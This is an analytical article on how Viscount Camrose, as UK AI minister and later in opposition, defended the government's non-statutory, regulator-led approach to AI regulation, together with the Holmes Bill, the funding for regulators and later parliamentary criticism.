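# Viscount Camrose's defence of the UK's non-statutory approach to AI regulation

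## Who Camrose is and what he was defending

Jonathan Berry, the fifth Viscount Camrose, was the United Kingdom's minister for artificial intelligence and intellectual property from March 2023 to July 2024, in Rishi Sunak's Conservative government. He answered for AI policy in the House of Lords, the unelected upper chamber of Parliament. There he defended the government's policy of passing no general law on AI for the time being. Existing regulators, such as Ofcom for communications and the Information Commissioner's Office for personal data, would apply a common set of principles to AI in their own fields. A government team would watch for risks and for gaps between regulators. The government might later impose binding rules on the companies building the most capable models, but only once ministers understood the risks better.

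This approach is usually called "non-statutory". A statute is an Act of Parliament, and a non-statutory policy works through guidance and requests without a new Act. A company does not break the law just by ignoring such guidance. Older statutes on matters like data protection and equality continued to apply to AI.

### From minister to life peer

Camrose was a Parliamentary Under-Secretary of State, the lowest of the main ministerial ranks, at the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), which Sunak had created the month before. *Peer appointed as IP Minister* (2023), a notice from CITMA, the trade mark attorneys' professional body, describes the post as new. IAPP's *The Viscount Camrose*, a profile from an association of privacy professionals, lists his duties, which ranged from cyber security to the Ordnance Survey mapping agency and included all of DSIT's business in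 the Lords. His superior, the Secretary of State Michelle Donelan, sat in the Commons, so questions about AI in the Lords came to him. Before becoming a minister, he led change management for digital projects at BP and Shell, according to the government's *Citations for peerages May 26* (2026). In January 2026 he told peers that he had taken his first university course on AI in 1999, according to *AI Systems* (2026) in Hansard, the official record of what members say in Parliament.

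Camrose was a minister from 7 March 2023 to 5 July 2024, the day after the Conservatives lost the general election, according to the career record in UK Parliament's *Viscount Camrose*. He then shadowed the same department for the opposition from 1 September 2024 until 29 April 2026, when he lost his seat in the House of Lords. Since 2022 he had held one of the seats kept for hereditary peers after the 1999 reform, and an Act of March 2026 removed all of these peers at the end of the parliamentary session. Two weeks later the government announced life peerages for 26 of them. *Political Peerages May 2026* (2026) lists Camrose as a nominee of the Conservative leader. His new title is Lord Berry, but he is still Viscount Camrose in the chamber because the standing orders have members use their senior title, as the House of Lords Library explains. He returned on 12 June 2026, according to a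 count Brooke (2026) kept on a forum for peerage enthusiasts in *Hereditary Peers given Life Peerages, 2026*.

His present role is somewhat unclear. Parliament's record lists no front-bench post for him after April 2026, but he has continued to speak for the Conservatives on technology. Westminster Brief's *Viscount Camrose* includes his questions from July 2026 on AI legislation and the government's decision to abolish DSIT. Kanishka Narayan is now responsible for AI policy and, according to the official biography *The Rt Hon Kanishka Narayan MP*, works jointly in the Cabinet Office and a new Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade.

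### The documents and the occasions

A white paper sets out what a UK government proposes to do, often before the government drafts a bill. Ministers may hold a consultation, in which they invite comments on the proposals, and later publish a response describing the comments and what ministers have decided. Neither the white paper nor the response changes the law.

The government published its white paper, *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation*, in March 2023, the month Camrose took office, but he did not devise it. He told a Lords committee that November that the white paper was the main thing his side of the department had produced "before I took on the role", and he credited the AI Council, a panel of outside advisers, with much of the expertise in it. Donelan (2024) later summarised it as a decision to give existing regulators five principles, and to add a central function to keep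 the regime coherent and find gaps and overlaps, rather than design a new regulatory system from scratch. The government made no commitment to legislate. Camrose said the consultation drew more than 400 written responses. Officials and ministers heard from over 300 more people at round tables and workshops.

The government response followed on 6 February 2024. It kept the design, added money, including £10 million to build up regulators' expertise in AI, and asked regulators to publish their plans by the end of April. The bigger change was in how it treated highly capable general-purpose AI, the government's term for models that can do a wide range of tasks at least as well as the most advanced models of the day. Donelan announced "early thinking" on binding requirements for their developers and accepted that every country would eventually need to legislate for the technology. She also listed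 Google DeepMind, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic as supporters of the British approach, along with two research organisations, the Centre for Long-Term Resilience and the Centre for the Governance of AI. The research organisations' support counts for more because the companies had an obvious interest in light rules, though Donelan did not say which parts of the policy the organisations had endorsed.

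Camrose made the government's case on five main occasions. On 24 July 2023 he closed a general debate on advanced AI (Hansard, 2023). On 14 November he took an oral question in the chamber, where peers questioned him for a few minutes about whether Britain would follow the new American executive order on AI (Hansard, 2023). On 28 November he and two officials gave evidence to a Communications and Digital Select Committee inquiry (transcript in *Large language models*, 2023).

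The last two occasions arose from a private member's bill, which is a bill introduced by a member of either House who is not a minister. Lord Holmes of Richmond, a Conservative like Camrose, had introduced the Artificial Intelligence (Regulation) Bill in November 2023 to create an AI authority. Few such bills become law, as Lewis Silkin's *Could an artificial intelligence bill become reality* (2023) notes, but a minister has to explain the government's position on them. Camrose did so at second reading, the debate on a bill's principles, on 22 March 2024, and at third reading, its last stage in the Lords, on 10 May. Both speeches are in Hansard's *Artificial Intelligence (Regulation) Bill [HL]* (2024).

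### The speech of 24 July 2023

The July speech is an early statement of Camrose's whole case, which he made to a doubtful audience. Lord Ravensdale, an engineer who belongs to no party, had moved that the House "take note" of advanced AI, a motion that lets peers debate a subject without deciding policy. He found the white paper "pretty sensible" but thought events had overtaken parts of it, and he asked the government to at least consider putting the paper's five principles into law. Lord Browne of Ladyton, for Labour, asked when ministers would find parliamentary time for the question. Lord Clement-Jones, for the Liberal Democrats, predicted "toothless exhortation" from regulators and no regulation in areas that lacked one.

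Camrose began with the economy, citing analysts who expected growth to triple in countries that made the most of AI. He then named the risks of unfair bias in data, answers that chatbots make up, and a superintelligence endangering humanity, a possibility he thought difficult to measure. Drawing on the white paper, he said that unless regulation dealt with the significant risks, the public would not trust AI and the country would miss part of the benefit.

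He then said the principles would set out what responsible AI looks like. Technical standards and "assurance techniques", ways of checking that a system behaves as its maker claims, would help companies follow them. Regulators would apply the principles using their knowledge of their own sectors, and a regulatory sandbox, where firms try out products under a regulator's supervision, would help them learn what good practice is. He said the government was speeding up work on the central functions, which would scan for risks, including existential ones. He called the framework "proportionate, outcomes-focused and adaptable" and described the white paper as a first step, saying ministers were "unafraid to take further steps if needed".

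Camrose could also point to government funding. The government had earmarked £900 million for computing power and had invested about £2.5 billion in AI since 2014. It had also announced an initial £100 million for the Foundation Model Taskforce, a new team under Ian Hogarth that would report directly to the Prime Minister and the Technology Secretary.

Camrose spent much of the rest of the speech answering specific concerns by pointing to laws already in force or before Parliament. He cited the Online Safety Bill, then close to becoming law, in response to concerns about AI-made disinformation and chatbots that radicalise young people, and data protection, human rights, health and safety and employment law in response to concerns about surveillance at work. He confirmed the government's view that copying works to extract data from them infringes copyright unless a licence or an exception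 permits it, and he hoped that talks between the AI and creative industries would produce a code of practice. He quoted a World Economic Forum survey in which half of organisations expected AI to create job growth and a quarter expected job losses. He said Britain should adopt military AI safely, but "with pace and purpose". He also mentioned work through the G7 and the OECD, a United Nations Security Council briefing on AI that the Foreign Secretary had chaired six days earlier, and an AI safety summit that the UK would host before the end of the year.

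This was a reasonable answer to the charge that nobody was regulating AI, because existing law did cover several of the harms peers had raised. It was a weaker answer to their requests, since Camrose gave Browne no date for legislation and did not take up Ravensdale's proposal about the principles. Ravensdale ended the debate hoping for an AI bill in the King's Speech, the government's yearly list of planned laws. The November speech included no such bill, as Labour's Lord Bassam of Brighton pointed out to Camrose a week later.

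### Safety, innovation and trust

Camrose made his most general version of the argument from trust to the Communications and Digital Committee. Its chair, Baroness Stowell of Beeston, asked whether the government wanted Britain to be a hub for safety or to capitalise on the opportunities. He suspected "a false dichotomy between regulation, safety and innovation", perhaps a legacy of the early internet. He reasoned that safety was a precondition of innovation, because AI could bring prosperity and better health only if people adopted it, and for people to adopt it, it had to be safe and "not only trusted but worthy of people's trust".

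Strictly, the argument is about adoption. A laboratory can keep inventing stronger models that the public distrusts, so safety might be necessary for wide use of AI without being necessary for progress in building it. Camrose also gave the committee no evidence of how far distrust was holding people back. Still, few of his critics disputed the premise, and several had already stated it themselves. In the July debate Browne had also warned against a "false dichotomy" between regulatory rigour and innovation, but he drew the opposite conclusion from Camrose, arguing that clear signals that regulation was coming would give companies the confidence to plan and invest. Clement-Jones said in the same debate that regulation could be the key to winning public trust.

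The two sides agreed that safety helps innovation but disagreed about whether trust needs a statute, which the argument from trust cannot settle. To justify waiting, Camrose also had to argue that a law written too early would be a bad law, and most of his later exchanges with peers were about this.

Stowell pressed the point, asking Camrose at least to acknowledge that the government had moved towards "safety first" after publishing a white paper that did not put safety first. "I do acknowledge that," he said, adding that perhaps "the tone, if not the substance" of the white paper had stressed innovation at the expense of safety. He insisted that its content had not, and said he wished the government could talk about both with equal emphasis.

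The shift she meant had begun by the summer. In July, Clement-Jones had complained that Sunak seemed to oscillate, with an almost entirely voluntary white paper one month and talk of existential risk shortly after. At the UK's Bletchley Park summit at the start of November 2023, 28 countries and the European Union agreed the Bletchley declaration, a shared statement on the opportunities and risks of frontier AI (the most advanced models). The summit also led to an international report on the science of AI safety under the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio.

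Around the same time, the government turned Hogarth's taskforce, by then called the Frontier AI Taskforce, into the AI Safety Institute. When Baroness Harding of Winscombe remarked that the body had changed its name twice, Camrose replied that its form had changed too. He told the committee that its purposes were to evaluate frontier systems, carry out and support basic safety research, and exchange information at home and abroad. Its budget was about £65 million a year for the rest of the decade, or £400 million in all, provided it continued to show its worth. The institute, since renamed the AI Security Institute, is not a regulator, and in 2023 it relied on companies agreeing to let it test their models.

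Camrose's distinction between tone and substance is fairly convincing for the white paper alone. Safety was one of its five principles, and the warning about public trust that he repeated in July came from the paper. The distinction is less convincing for the year as a whole, because an international summit and a state laboratory for testing frontier models are more than a change of tone. Neither was among the white paper's proposals as Donelan summarised them.

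By the following spring, Camrose was using the summits in his defence. At the Holmes Bill's third reading, Lord Empey, an Ulster Unionist, complained that Sunak had set an international lead but Britain was now losing momentum. He said the European Union's position was already clear, while no British legislation was in sight. Camrose disagreed, answering that the UK would co-host the next AI safety summit with South Korea in a couple of weeks.

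## Existing regulators, five principles and no new law

Under Camrose's policy, existing regulators would do most of the work. Each would decide what the five principles meant in its own field and apply them using its existing legal powers. Ministers would look for gaps in those powers and might later ask Parliament to require regulators to take the principles into account.

### The principles and the powers behind them

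The government set out the principles in the white paper and repeated them in its response of February 2024, the UK government's *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation* (2024):

- Safety, security and robustness: a system should work reliably and withstand attack.
- Appropriate transparency and explainability: people should be able to find out when an organisation is using AI and, where the risk warrants it, how the system reaches its results.
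- Fairness: a system should not discriminate unlawfully or undermine people's legal rights.
- Accountability and governance: someone identifiable should oversee the system and answer for it.
- Contestability and redress: people should have a way to challenge a harmful decision.

Over half of consultation respondents thought the five principles would cover the main risks if regulators implemented them effectively. Some wanted human rights added, but the government declined because human rights law already binds regulators.

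The principles gave regulators no new powers. Using their existing powers, the Information Commissioner's Office updated its data protection guidance to cover fairness in AI, and the Competition and Markets Authority reviewed the market for foundation models, the large models that companies adapt for many uses. The medicines regulator can go further, because a 2021 Act lets it order unsafe medical devices off the market. So the safety principle had force in medicine, but it might be only advice in a field with a weaker regulator or none.

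At the second reading of the Holmes Bill in March 2024, Camrose said the strength of the approach was that regulators "can act now", according to Hansard. They did not have to wait for an Act or for a new body to hire staff. He also argued that principles would let regulators keep pace with the technology. His defence rested on the view in the government response that the risk from most AI depends on where and how people use it. A mistake by the same language model matters more in a hospital than in a video game, and a health regulator is better placed to judge it.

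The point about speed was sound, since several regulators had acted within a year of the white paper. The approach was less good at avoiding overlap, because existing regulators' remits already overlap. Many respondents warned of duplication and gaps unless someone in government coordinated the regulators.

### A duty to have regard

A public body with a duty to have "due regard" to something must consider it properly when making decisions. It can still conclude that other things matter more, and it gains no new powers. Such a duty would have required regulators to consider the AI principles and allowed a court to check whether they had.

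The government was never quite clear whether it would create a statutory duty. The law firm Walker Morris (2023) reported that ministers anticipated in the white paper wanting a duty after a period of non-statutory implementation. In its response the government repeated that it anticipated introducing one, but in the next paragraph it promised to evaluate whether a duty was "necessary and effective", and elsewhere it said only that it would "keep this under review". Six weeks later Camrose told peers, "We anticipate having to introduce a statutory duty". He added that ministers wanted to test their approach first and would keep it under review.

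Camrose's phrase "having to" went slightly further than the response, because it implied that the government would need to introduce the duty, not just that it might choose to. It was probably not a new commitment, since he gave no date and was opposing a bill that would have put the principles into law. The response listed what would inform the decision: the regulators' own plans, a review of their powers, and the government's wider thinking on AI legislation. But it did not specify what findings would lead to a duty, so a regulator could not tell how close the government was to introducing one.

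Most respondents to the consultation agreed that a duty would clarify and strengthen regulators' mandates. Nearly a quarter said regulators would need more resources and skills to carry it out, and about a third wanted further targeted legislation, often to widen regulators' powers. Others thought a rushed duty could disrupt regulation and innovation, and recommended reviewing the idea after a trial period. This last group gave Camrose's caution some support outside government, but they also wanted the review to reach a decision.

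### A rejected job candidate

The government response includes a fictional case that tests the whole arrangement well. An accountancy firm, Count Your Pennies Ltd, buys a ready-made recruitment tool from a British company, Quantum Talent Technologies. The tool shortlists candidates automatically from their application forms. Quantum built it on a foundation model that a company outside the UK had trained on biased employment records. The tool rejects a Ms Smith, who is clearly suited to the job. She queries the decision, gets an unsatisfactory answer from the recruiting manager and brings a discrimination claim. An investigation finds that the tool discriminates.

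Two of the principles, fairness and redress, apply. But Ms Smith cannot sue under a principle, so her claim rests on equality law, chiefly the Equality Act 2010. Under that law, the last company in the chain, Count Your Pennies, will usually be liable. Quantum would be liable under it only if it counted as the accountancy firm's agent or had taken on the obligation by contract. A negligence claim might succeed against a company further up the chain if that company owed a duty of care and its breach caused foreseeable damage. The foreign developer is the hardest to hold liable, partly because some laws apply only to companies based in the UK.

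Two regulators have an interest in the case. The Information Commissioner's Office could take action against Count Your Pennies for handling Ms Smith's personal data unfairly or unlawfully. The Equality and Human Rights Commission oversees equality law, but the UK government acknowledged that it is difficult under this law to hold anyone liable except the company using the system.

This result has some merit. Ms Smith has a British employer to pursue, and employers who fear such claims have a reason to demand guarantees from their suppliers. But a small accountancy firm has little chance of finding bias in someone else's model, and the developer, which could have dealt with it, has little legal reason to. The government recognised the problem, warning that such cases could lead to harm and make firms reluctant to adopt AI, and promised to keep analysing who should be responsible.

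A duty to have regard to the principles would not have solved this, because the equality commission could take fairness as seriously as possible and still have no effective claim against the foreign developer. The case also assumes that Ms Smith suspects something and can afford to pursue it. Most respondents thought existing routes to redress were inadequate, noting that AI harms can be hard to identify and litigation is expensive.

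### The Holmes Bill, clause by clause

Lord Holmes used almost the same example at second reading, asking where people could go if an AI system wrongly left them off a shortlist. He gave it as one of the gaps between regulators found by the Ada Lovelace Institute, which researches the effects of data and AI on society.

Clause 1 of Holmes's bill would have created an AI authority to assess whether all existing regulators were equipped for AI and identify gaps. Holmes denied that he wanted a "do-it-all, huge, cumbersome regulator" and said his authority would not be much bigger in scope than the unit the government was planning. Camrose replied that a non-statutory central function inside his department was the most proportionate way to do this for now, but accepted that there might later be a case for moving it out of central government. The proposals both kept the existing regulators and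 differed mainly over whether the body monitoring them should be independent of ministers and have a basis in law.

Clause 2 would have put principles into statute, many of them from the white paper. Holmes said that if they were good enough for the white paper, the government should commit to them. Camrose answered by pointing to the duty he expected to have to introduce.

Clause 4 required organisations to have an AI responsible officer to ensure they used AI safely, ethically and without bias. Camrose said it was too soon to require this even of the companies building the most capable systems, and that for most uses it could quickly become a disproportionate burden. Holmes had already tried to address the concern about burden by saying that the role need not be full-time in a start-up and by making it subject to a principle of proportionality. Camrose did not say why he thought those limits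 insufficient.

Under clause 5, companies would have to label products and services that used AI, and report to the authority any third-party data or intellectual property they used. Camrose said that no labelling technology had yet been "proven to be both technically and organisationally feasible at scale". This was a fair objection to compulsory marking of AI-generated images and text, since people can remove or evade such marks. It does not really apply to telling job applicants that software will sort their forms, because that needs only a sentence on the form. Most respondents to the government's own consultation had supported requiring organisations to make clear when they use AI.

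Camrose was more sympathetic to clause 3, on regulatory sandboxes, and pointed to a new advisory service for innovators that four regulators would run together. He did not respond to clause 6, on public engagement, which Holmes thought was probably the most important in the bill, or to clause 8, which allowed for offences and fines.

### Doubts about the regulators and about a single authority

Several critics thought it was a mistake to rely on the existing regulators. Lord Clement-Jones said the government had given them no new powers and no lead regulator, and expected them to "somehow join the dots". He pointed out that the workplace had no effective regulator, which is Ms Smith's difficulty. Baroness Kidron, a crossbencher who campaigns for children's rights online, quoted the Ada Lovelace Institute's description of the policy as "all eyes, no hands". The institute meant that the government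 had built up its ability to foresee risks but not the powers or resources to prevent them.

Lord Thomas of Cwmgiedd, a former Lord Chief Justice, argued that AI needed consistent standards. He said courts in the industrial revolution had sometimes made the mistake of making separate rules for separate markets. He called leaving the current regulatory system in place the "fundamental flaw" in the government's policy. He favoured simple principles and self-regulation under a regulator independent of ministers, though he did not want a large new one.

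Lord Young of Cookham had looked through the government's documents for a list of all the regulators and what they regulate, and had not found one. In education alone, he named a department, a schools inspectorate, an exams regulator and a universities regulator, and asked which of them was looking at AI that marks homework. He wanted to keep the bill's requirement for a gap analysis even if the rest of the bill failed. Camrose promised to review regulators' powers and remits but did not offer a list, and Holmes asked him for one again at the end of the debate.

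It is still unclear how many regulators are involved. The government asked 14 bodies for AI plans in 2024 and wrote to 19 regulators in January 2026. A month later, Computer Weekly's *Lack of resources greatest hurdle for regulating AI, MPs told* reported that at least 13 had remits relating to AI. Because the policy relies on existing regulators to cover the economy, the government needs to know which parts they do not cover.

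Other peers, including three of Camrose and Holmes's fellow Conservatives, doubted that a new authority would do better. Baroness Stowell could not support the bill because she disagreed with creating an AI authority. She wanted existing regulators "equipped and empowered", and feared that extensive rules would protect the big technology companies from competition. Lord Vaizey, a former culture minister, thought the government's approach was right and that this was not necessarily the time for an AI safety regulator. Lord Ranger said the proposed authority had too many jobs, from overseeing other regulators to monitoring risks across the economy, and would need "vast cross-cutting capability and resources".

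Ranger's objection has some force, but much of it also applies to the government's plan. Camrose also needed a team that could assess every regulator and follow risks across the whole economy, and putting it inside a department did not make that job smaller. Vaizey gave a better reason to build on existing regulators. He thought Ofcom's staff and expertise mattered more than the text of the Online Safety Act, though Ofcom had built up that staff to enforce the Act, which gave it new powers.

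### The regulators' plans and the end of the bill

The government asked regulators for their plans, including the Financial Conduct Authority, the Bank of England and the Office for Nuclear Regulation. It suggested that each describe the AI risks in its field, the steps it was taking on the principles, how its current capability compared with what it needed, and its plans for the next 12 months.

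At the bill's third reading on 10 May, Camrose told peers that the regulators had published their updates and that the government had put them on a single web page. The updates covered the opportunities and risks of AI in each field and what the regulators were doing about them, according to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence (Regulation) Bill [HL]* (2024), which reproduces the official record. Publishing them improved openness, since anyone could now see which regulators had a plan. But the updates were only limited evidence that the policy was working, because the regulators were describing their own readiness and the government had left the form and substance to them.

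The updates were supposed to help ministers decide on the duty to have regard, but the Conservatives lost office in July without introducing it. The Holmes Bill went to the Commons after its third reading and lapsed there two weeks later, when the session ended for the general election. Holmes reintroduced it in the next session. A campaign group was still referring to it in evidence that a parliamentary committee published in April 2026, as Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence (Regulation) Bill [HL] 2024-26 Alert Sample* records. That session ended the same month without the bill becoming law.

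### The same model under Labour

In opposition, Labour had been impatient with Camrose. At second reading, Baroness Twycross said a Labour government would "act decisively and not delay", and at third reading, Lord Leong promised that it would urgently introduce binding regulation.

In office, Labour has largely kept the Conservative model. Holmes secured a short debate on AI regulation on 4 June 2026 (extracts in Parallel Parliament, 2026). The minister, Baroness Lloyd of Effra, said most AI systems should be regulated "at the point of use". In her letters to regulators, she asked how they would enable safe innovation with AI, a narrower request than the one in 2024, which also covered risks and the regulators' own shortcomings. She rejected a single AI regulator for legal services because it might duplicate existing ones. A planned bill on regulation and growth would let businesses test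 new products in sandboxes across the economy, but she announced no general AI law.

Lord Harper, a former minister under Sunak, asked why Labour had dropped its earlier commitment to legislate across sectors. Lloyd replied that AI has many applications, that regulators understand their own sectors, and that laws such as the Online Safety Act already apply to it. Camrose could have given the same answer. It explains why Labour likes the model but not why it changed its mind. Harper wanted a short Act requiring existing regulators to adopt a set of principles. His own government had expected to do much the same but never did.

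Three months later the Joint Committee on Human Rights, which has members from both Houses, published a much more critical assessment, based on an inquiry with over 70 written submissions and ten evidence sessions. *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) called the legal landscape "patchy and confused" and found that no single body coordinated the regulation of AI. It also objected that developers were too free to pass liability on to the organisations that use their systems, since those organisations are often less able to spot risks. The government's own recruitment case had the same weakness two and a half years earlier.

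The Joint Committee on Human Rights' main proposals, set out in *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (2026), include an AI Act and an independent statutory body that would take complaints, set codes of practice and punish wrongdoing. The committee also wants to ban some uses of AI and require advance approval for others that pose a high risk. Rijo (2026), in *UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers*, counted 20 recommendations and highlighted the proposal to place due diligence duties on developers as well as on the organisations that use their systems.

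Under these rules Ms Smith would be told about the AI and have one place to complain, and the model's developer would have duties of its own. The committee has a stronger case here than Camrose had, because existing regulators cannot use powers that Parliament has not given them. It is less clear how well a new body would enforce those duties against a company abroad. The committee's chair, Alex Sobel, said no country yet had a legislative and regulatory approach to AI that was "fit for purpose", so the committee had no successful example to cite.

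## The central risk function and the money for regulators

The government planned to support existing regulators with a central function inside DSIT and with new money.

### What the central function was for

In its February 2024 response, the UK government said it had recruited a team with backgrounds in data science, engineering, economics and law to monitor AI risks across the economy. The team would keep a register of these risks as a "single source of truth" for regulators, departments and outside groups. The team would also look for risks that no regulator covered or that existing rules handled badly, so that ministers could decide where to act. In Ms Smith's case, for example, the team could have recorded that the equality commission had no good way to pursue the foreign developer.

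The central function would also help regulators work together. A steering committee of officials and regulators would guide this work, partly to stop regulators issuing contradictory guidance. Officials would review regulators' powers and consult on ways to measure whether the whole regime was working. Nearly all respondents to the consultation agreed that this work should happen centrally, though many wanted more detail.

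Camrose told the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee in November 2023 that the set-up let the government move at speed without creating "too many brand-new bodies" (*Corrected oral evidence*, 2023). He said it also made new bodies less likely to overlap confusingly with old ones. He was defending the arrangement as a whole, but both reasons apply to a team inside DSIT. The government promised only that it would run the function itself "initially".

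The team sat inside DSIT, and its job included judging how well the government's own measures against AI risk were working, which is awkward for officials who answer to the minister responsible for those measures. The government had also disbanded two outside panels, the AI Council and the board of the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation. Camrose said that preparing for quarterly council meetings had slowed the department down, and that it now consulted a pool of experts as needed. This may well have been quicker, but it left the government to decide when it wanted outside advice.

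### How the function differed from the AI Safety Institute

In answer to a question from Baroness Harding, Camrose said that the central AI risk function and the AI Safety Institute were separate organisations. The risk function looked for emerging risks, with a focus on "today's technology", and advised regulators on building their capability. The institute tested frontier models and had "more of a leadership role".

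Lizzie Greenhalgh, the official responsible for AI regulation, described the division of work somewhat differently. She said the risk function considered all AI risks, including those from frontier models, as well as how widely people were adopting AI and how vulnerable society was to it. Her colleague Sam Cannicott added that the institute's evaluations would feed into this work. On their account, the institute would find out what a model could do, and the risk function would work out what this meant for the country.

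That division of labour is sensible, but it left unclear where regulators could get help. Eight months after the white paper, Harding asked whom they should go to for guidance or technical expertise. Greenhalgh said the government had prioritised the risk function and was still setting up the parts that would support regulators. Camrose had just conceded that "our acronyms are not ideal" and listed several other bodies with a role, including the AI Standards Hub and a monitoring and evaluation function.

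Regulators could not expect instructions from the institute either. Donelan (2024) told the committee the following May that the institute would "not determine government regulation". Camrose explained in a written answer in UK Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2024) that it reported directly to Donelan as Secretary of State. He said it would publish its findings where appropriate, after considering whether they contained commercial, sensitive or national security information.

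### The risk register and other promises

Greenhalgh told the committee that the government had committed in the white paper to publish an AI risk register after about 12 months, around March 2024. In its February response, the government promised only a targeted consultation on the register during 2024. Camrose told peers in March that this would begin shortly. He did not mention the register on 10 May, when he listed the government's recent progress at the Holmes Bill's third reading. It is unclear whether his government or its successor ever published one.

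The delay mattered because the register was supposed to show where regulators' powers fell short. Without it, outsiders could not check which risks the government thought it had covered, and it was harder to meet Lord Young of Cookham's request for a list of who regulated what.

Ministers were also inconsistent about how far they had got in setting up the team itself. In a Lords exchange in Hansard's *Artificial Intelligence*, Camrose cited the "recently created central AI risk function" as an existing protection in Britain, and on 28 November 2023 he told the committee that the government had set it up. In May 2024, according to Hansard, he said only that the government had "taken steps to establish" a risk-monitoring function. This may just have been loose wording, as the government had announced the team's recruitment in February. The delay to the steering committee was clearer. The government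 had promised it by spring 2024, but in May Camrose said officials were still designing it. He said he would report again in the summer, but the general election came first.

The regulators' own parts of the plan went better. Regulators published their plans, and four of them opened a joint advisory service on schedule. This gives some support to Camrose's view that existing bodies can act quickly, but only the government could do the central coordinating work.

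DSIT had about 20 people working on AI in February 2023 and more than 160 by the end of that year, and it planned to have over 270 in 2024. These figures combine policy staff with the AI Safety Institute, so they do not show how many people worked on risks across the economy. Harding asked for the risk function's budget and headcount at the November hearing. Greenhalgh did not know the budget. She described "a brilliant team" that included economists, lawyers and AI forecasters, but did not say how many people were in it, and offered to write with the details.

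Camrose wrote to the Communications and Digital Select Committee on 8 December, and the committee published his letter in January as *Letter to the Chair from Viscount Camrose* (2024). The chair, Baroness Stowell, wrote to him again on 12 December, and he sent another letter on 16 January, according to the committee's publications list. The letters evidently did not settle the matter, because the committee's February report had a section headed "Where are the central functions?"

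### Where the £100 million went

In March 2024 Camrose told peers that the government was spending more than £100 million to upskill regulators and support research. Most of the money was for research. The government had announced these sums on 6 February:

| Purpose | Amount |
|---|---|
| Nine AI research hubs | £80 million |
| Skills and tools for regulators | £10 million |
| Research partnership with the United States | £9 million |
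| Research on responsible AI in areas such as education and policing | £2 million |

These four items total £101 million, of which regulators received about a tenth. The press release *UK signals step change for regulators to strengthen AI leadership* also lists £19 million for 21 projects on trustworthy AI, which came from a research fund the government had already announced. If the total includes that money, the regulators' share is smaller.

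The research hubs were to work on subjects such as healthcare, chemistry and mathematics. Regulators might benefit from them, since UK Research and Innovation, the main public research funder, promised to improve links between regulators and the AI research it funded. But this would help regulators much less directly than money to hire someone who can examine an AI system. Camrose's description was accurate, but a listener could easily have thought regulators were getting far more than they were.

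The £10 million fund for regulators equalled less than two months of the AI Safety Institute's budget, which Camrose put at about £65 million a year. Shared equally among the 14 bodies that the government asked for AI plans in 2024, the fund would have given each about £700,000. The press release also mentioned £100 million invested in the institute, which is separate from the £100 million package.

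Some of this gap is reasonable. The institute had to pay for computing power, a highly secure workplace and specialist staff, while regulators already had their own budgets. But the government relied on regulators to deal with almost all uses of AI, and it put much more new money into studying the most advanced models.

The £10 million also replaced the white paper's proposal for a central pool of AI experts whom regulators could share. Most consultation respondents thought a pool was the most effective way to fill gaps in expertise, but the government decided against it after regulators said they needed tools and skills specific to their own fields, and support that respected their independence. The government hoped the new fund would particularly help regulators with little AI expertise.

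Both plans have advantages. A medicines regulator needs people who understand medical devices as well as machine learning, and an expert on loan from a department might make it look less independent. But a small regulator may struggle to recruit even one good specialist, and with a shared team it would not have needed to. The government announced the fund before deciding how to distribute it, and Camrose did not mention it in his May update. It is unclear how the money was eventually spent.

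### The AI and Digital Hub

The joint advisory service, the AI and Digital Hub, opened as a pilot on 22 April 2024 with up to £2 million from the government. Ofcom, the Competition and Markets Authority, the Financial Conduct Authority and the Information Commissioner's Office ran it through their Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum. A company with a new product could bring the forum a complex question that involved more than one regulator, instead of approaching each in turn. Camrose said this would help companies bring products to market more quickly and safely, and give regulators a place to work out how the white paper's principles applied.

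The hub was a practical answer to the complaint that companies had to deal with too many regulators, but it covered only four of them. The firm that sold the biased recruitment tool in the government's example would have needed advice on data protection and equality law. The Information Commissioner's Office could have helped with data protection, but the Equality and Human Rights Commission did not belong to the forum. The hub was for innovators, so someone like Ms Smith could not have used it to find out where to complain. It is unclear how many companies the pilot helped or whether it changed any regulator's guidance.

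### Complaints about pace and resources

The Lords committee published *Large language models and generative AI* (2024) on 2 February, four days before the government response. The committee wanted the government to resource the central support teams more quickly, according to a summary in techUK's *House of Lords inquiry report on LLMs released*. Members also had reason to worry about the regulators. At the November hearing, the Bishop of Leeds recalled regulators telling the committee that they could deal with whatever was coming but had no idea what it was.

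The government replied largely with its package of 6 February. Donelan said it had already set up a central function, and pointed to the new team and the money. Julian David, the chief executive of the technology trade body techUK, welcomed the response but said the next step was "getting the Central Function up and running". The legal scholar Sanchez-Graells was harsher in *High hopes but little movement for public sector AI use regulation*, calling the response self-congratulatory and the regulatory architecture still very much "under construction". David's remark is perhaps more telling, because techUK supported the policy and its members had good reason to want it to succeed.

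The committee worried that the government relied too much on outside experts. In May, Donelan replied that the government had brought technical expertise in-house, above all at the AI Safety Institute. This was a fair answer about frontier models, but it was less relevant to regulators, who needed their own experts.

The spending figures also support part of the Ada Lovelace Institute's complaint that the policy was "all eyes, no hands". The government gave generous funding to a body to examine advanced models and much less to the regulators that would have to act on its findings. But its monitoring was also incomplete, because the register that would have set out risks across the economy was late.

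Peers debated the committee's report on 21 November 2024, when Labour was in office and Camrose spoke for the opposition. According to Hansard's *Large Language Models and Generative AI (Communications and Digital Committee Report) Debate* (2024), one member of the committee said it had found significant variation in regulators' technical expertise and that there was "a pressing need" for the central functions to help coordinate them. In the same debate, Camrose called the report "compelling, balanced and, in my opinion, excellent", although it had criticised the pace of work in his former department.

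### The end of DSIT

Regulators' resources remained an issue after Camrose left government. On 16 July 2026, in an exchange published in Hansard's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a viscount told the Labour minister that a new cyber security bill would mean an "extremely significant expansion" of the powers and workload of regulators already responsible for AI. He asked whether the government was making sure they had the necessary skills and resources. The viscount was very probably Camrose, since Westminster Brief lists a question from him on AI legislation that month.

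The minister replied that, after consultation, regulators would be able to change their funding and recover more of their costs through fees. She added that the National Cyber Security Centre would advise them, and that the Regulatory Innovation Office was helping them use AI to become more efficient. Fees could provide steadier funding than a single £10 million fund. But her answer on funding concerned the cyber security bill, and she did not say how regulators would pay for the extra work that AI created.

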